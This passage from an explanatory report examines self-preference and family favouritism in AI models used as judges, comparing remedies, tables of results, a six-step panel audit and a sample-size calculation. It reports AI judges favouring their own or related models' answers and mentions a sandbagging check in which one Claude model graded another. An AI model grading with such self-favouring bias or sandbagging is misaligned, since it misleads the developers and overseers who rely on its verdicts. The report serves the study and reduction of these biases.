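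Current practice varies. The leaderboard LMArena relies almost exclusively on human votes, according to *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*. Some benchmarks from 2026, such as CAREBench and *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows*, use judges from two or three developers and check whether each judge favours models from its own developer. Models from any other developer are then graded only by unrelated judges. Anthropic had one Claude model grade another in the sandbagging check described earlier.

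### Asking for separate verdicts on each quality

Of the four trials described here, only Yang and colleagues' tested a remedy for self-preference, and none tested one for favouritism towards related models. The team looked for pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They recorded how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias.

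The remedy was to have the judge pick a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take the majority. In four judges with high self-preference, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. It fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased, so the average reduction in the other three was about 10% to 19%, depending on how the team calculated the overall average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it slightly.

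Yang and colleagues suggest two tests for choosing judges. A judge should pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80% of the time, and its self-preference should be within 0.08 of zero. Only DeepSeek-V3-0324, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi Linear 48B passed both. The first test used only 100 pairs per judge, too few to show that Gemma 3 27B, which passed with 81%, is a better judge than Gemma 3 12B, which failed with 78%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51%, close to chance, but this may reflect the test's demand for a single-letter answer more than the model's ability.

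A judge that looks fair on one task may not be fair on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers in this study, at −0.229, but it favoured its own answers when grading code, as described earlier. Developers should therefore test a judge on the task and in the format they will use it for. The two tests also miss favouritism towards related models, which Yang and colleagues say they could not fully separate from self-preference.

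### Better prompts and both answer orders

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies for reducing bias across five judges. The strategy that worked best on ordinary chat questions gave the judge a scoring guide, had it reason step by step, and showed it the answers in both orders, declaring a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The table shows how often the judges matched the reference verdicts on 400 chat comparisons labelled by people and on about 200 trick comparisons, where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing.

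| Judge | Chat, simple prompt | Chat, combined strategy | Trick comparisons, simple prompt | Trick comparisons, combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

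Ties explain part of this pattern. People called 24% of the chat comparisons a tie, so a judge could agree with people more often by calling more ties. Llama's ties rose from 14 to 80 out of 400. The trick comparisons always have a winner, so every tie there counts as an error. Claude's improvement looks more substantial, because its agreement on chat rose even though its ties fell from 98 to 50.

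Agreement with people is also a poor measure of favouritism. A judge could agree with people more often overall than another judge does and still favour related models in close comparisons. Soumik built 100 pairs to test self-preference but put the scores in the released data files instead of the paper.

The study's results on formatting may be more useful for reducing favouritism. Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Model families format their answers differently, so a judge could favour answers from its own family because of their formatting. Converting every answer to one format before judging would be a simple precaution. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) supports this idea,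 reporting that response style affects self-preference and can help reduce it.

### A second model as auditor

In *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B answered questions whose prompts included a misleading cue, such as a claim that most people or leading experts chose a wrong option. A model from another family then read the question, the reasoning and the answer, checked the reasoning and gave the final answer. None of the four kinds of cue the team tested involved favouritism.

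| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o always audits | 82.4% |
| A different auditor for each kind of cue | 88.4% |

The wrong auditor made a model much less accurate. When the cue was a claim about majority opinion, Qwen2.5-72B was right 83.0% of the time alone but 40.0% with Kimi K2.5 as auditor. Kimi answered 87.5% of these questions correctly by itself, so skill at a task is a poor guide to skill at auditing.

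Replacing the judge might have been simpler than auditing it. Averaged over the four kinds of cue, Kimi alone was right 88.6% of the time, about as often as the best auditing system. Auditing makes more sense when a company can't replace its judge for reasons such as cost or data location.

The study also can't establish that an auditor should come from another family, because its only same-family chain started with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, while the cross-family chains started with Qwen2.5-72B.

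### Training a judge to resist bias

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples with misleading features. The twelve biases they tested included preferences for long answers, confident wording and attractive formatting, but not self-preference or family favouritism. On their main measure, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when they added a misleading feature fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the biased examples reduced it to 20.7%, so more than a third of the improvement came from general training in judging.

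The trained judge may have learned to distrust the misleading features instead of ignoring them. It was right 77.4% of the time when they were present and 72.1% when they were absent. In most of the training and test examples, the features favoured the worse answer, so a judge could usually pick the right answer by choosing the one they didn't favour.

Training against family favouritism could likewise teach a judge to mark down related models, if their answers always lost in the training examples. The examples should therefore include equal numbers of related models' answers that deserve to win and to lose.

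### How to audit a panel

Until a remedy has passed a direct test, a developer should measure the favouritism in its own panel of judges. The steps below build on the checks that Awuni and colleagues recommend.

1. Write down which judges and candidates are related, including known training ties, and set the rules for dropping a faulty judge before looking at the results. Hold back some prompts to confirm the finding. Awuni and colleagues reserved a third of theirs. After they had dropped unusable prompts, the average lift was 6.2 points on the 62 reserved prompts and 6.7 on the full set.

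2. Have every judge grade every candidate on the same prompts. If possible, include two judges from each family, so that one model's quirks don't pass for a family trait. To study relatives separately from self-preference, don't let any judge grade its own answers.

3. Show each pair in both orders and report how often the verdict reverses. A judge that reverses more than half its verdicts is following position, and it should not decide close comparisons. If the judges give scores instead, estimate their leniency from unrelated candidates.

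4. Calculate each family's lift by comparing its own judge with the other judges on the same candidate. Resample whole prompts to find the margin of error, because verdicts on the same prompt are not independent.

5. Repeat the analysis without each judge in turn, again comparing judges on the same candidate. Then repeat it without each candidate. When Awuni and colleagues removed one candidate family at a time, the average lift ranged from 6.3 to 10.2 points.

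6. Report the lifts with their margins of error, the reversal rates, and how the ranking changes with the make-up of the panel. Awuni and colleagues also suggest recording how predictable each answer is to each judge, since a large gap between related and unrelated answers is a warning sign. Give each judge's exact version, because a service can change the model behind a name, and repeat the audit when it does.

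### How many verdicts an audit needs

The number of verdicts depends on the smallest lift worth detecting. Suppose four judges each give n independent verdicts on each candidate, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The variance of one verdict is at most 0.25. The lift compares one judge's average with the average of three others, so its variance is

(0.25/n) × (1 + 1/3)

For an 80% chance of detecting the lift at the usual 5% significance level, it must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Solving for n gives

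n = 2.8² × 0.25 × (4/3) / lift² ≈ 2.61 / lift²

Detecting a lift of 6.7 points (0.067) therefore takes about 580 verdicts for each combination of judge and candidate. Detecting a lift of 3 points takes about 2,900, because halving the lift quadruples the number of verdicts needed.

Verdicts on the same prompt are usually correlated, which raises these numbers. With four candidates, a judge makes three comparisons per prompt that involve any given candidate. If the correlation between those three verdicts is 0.3, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, to about 930 for the larger lift and 4,650 for the smaller.

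Averaging the two answer orders can further reduce the number of verdicts needed. Awuni and colleagues had 582 order-averaged verdicts per combination, and their margins of error imply that they could have detected a lift of just under 4 points. Averaging turned many verdicts into ties, which vary less than wins and losses. But the ties also shrink the lift, which offsets some of the gain in precision.

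The AI verdicts themselves are affordable. Without the adjustment for shared prompts, detecting a 3-point lift takes about 970 prompts and 23,200 comparisons, each judged in both orders. At the prices Soumik reports, this would cost from about $25 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to $350 with Claude Sonnet 4.
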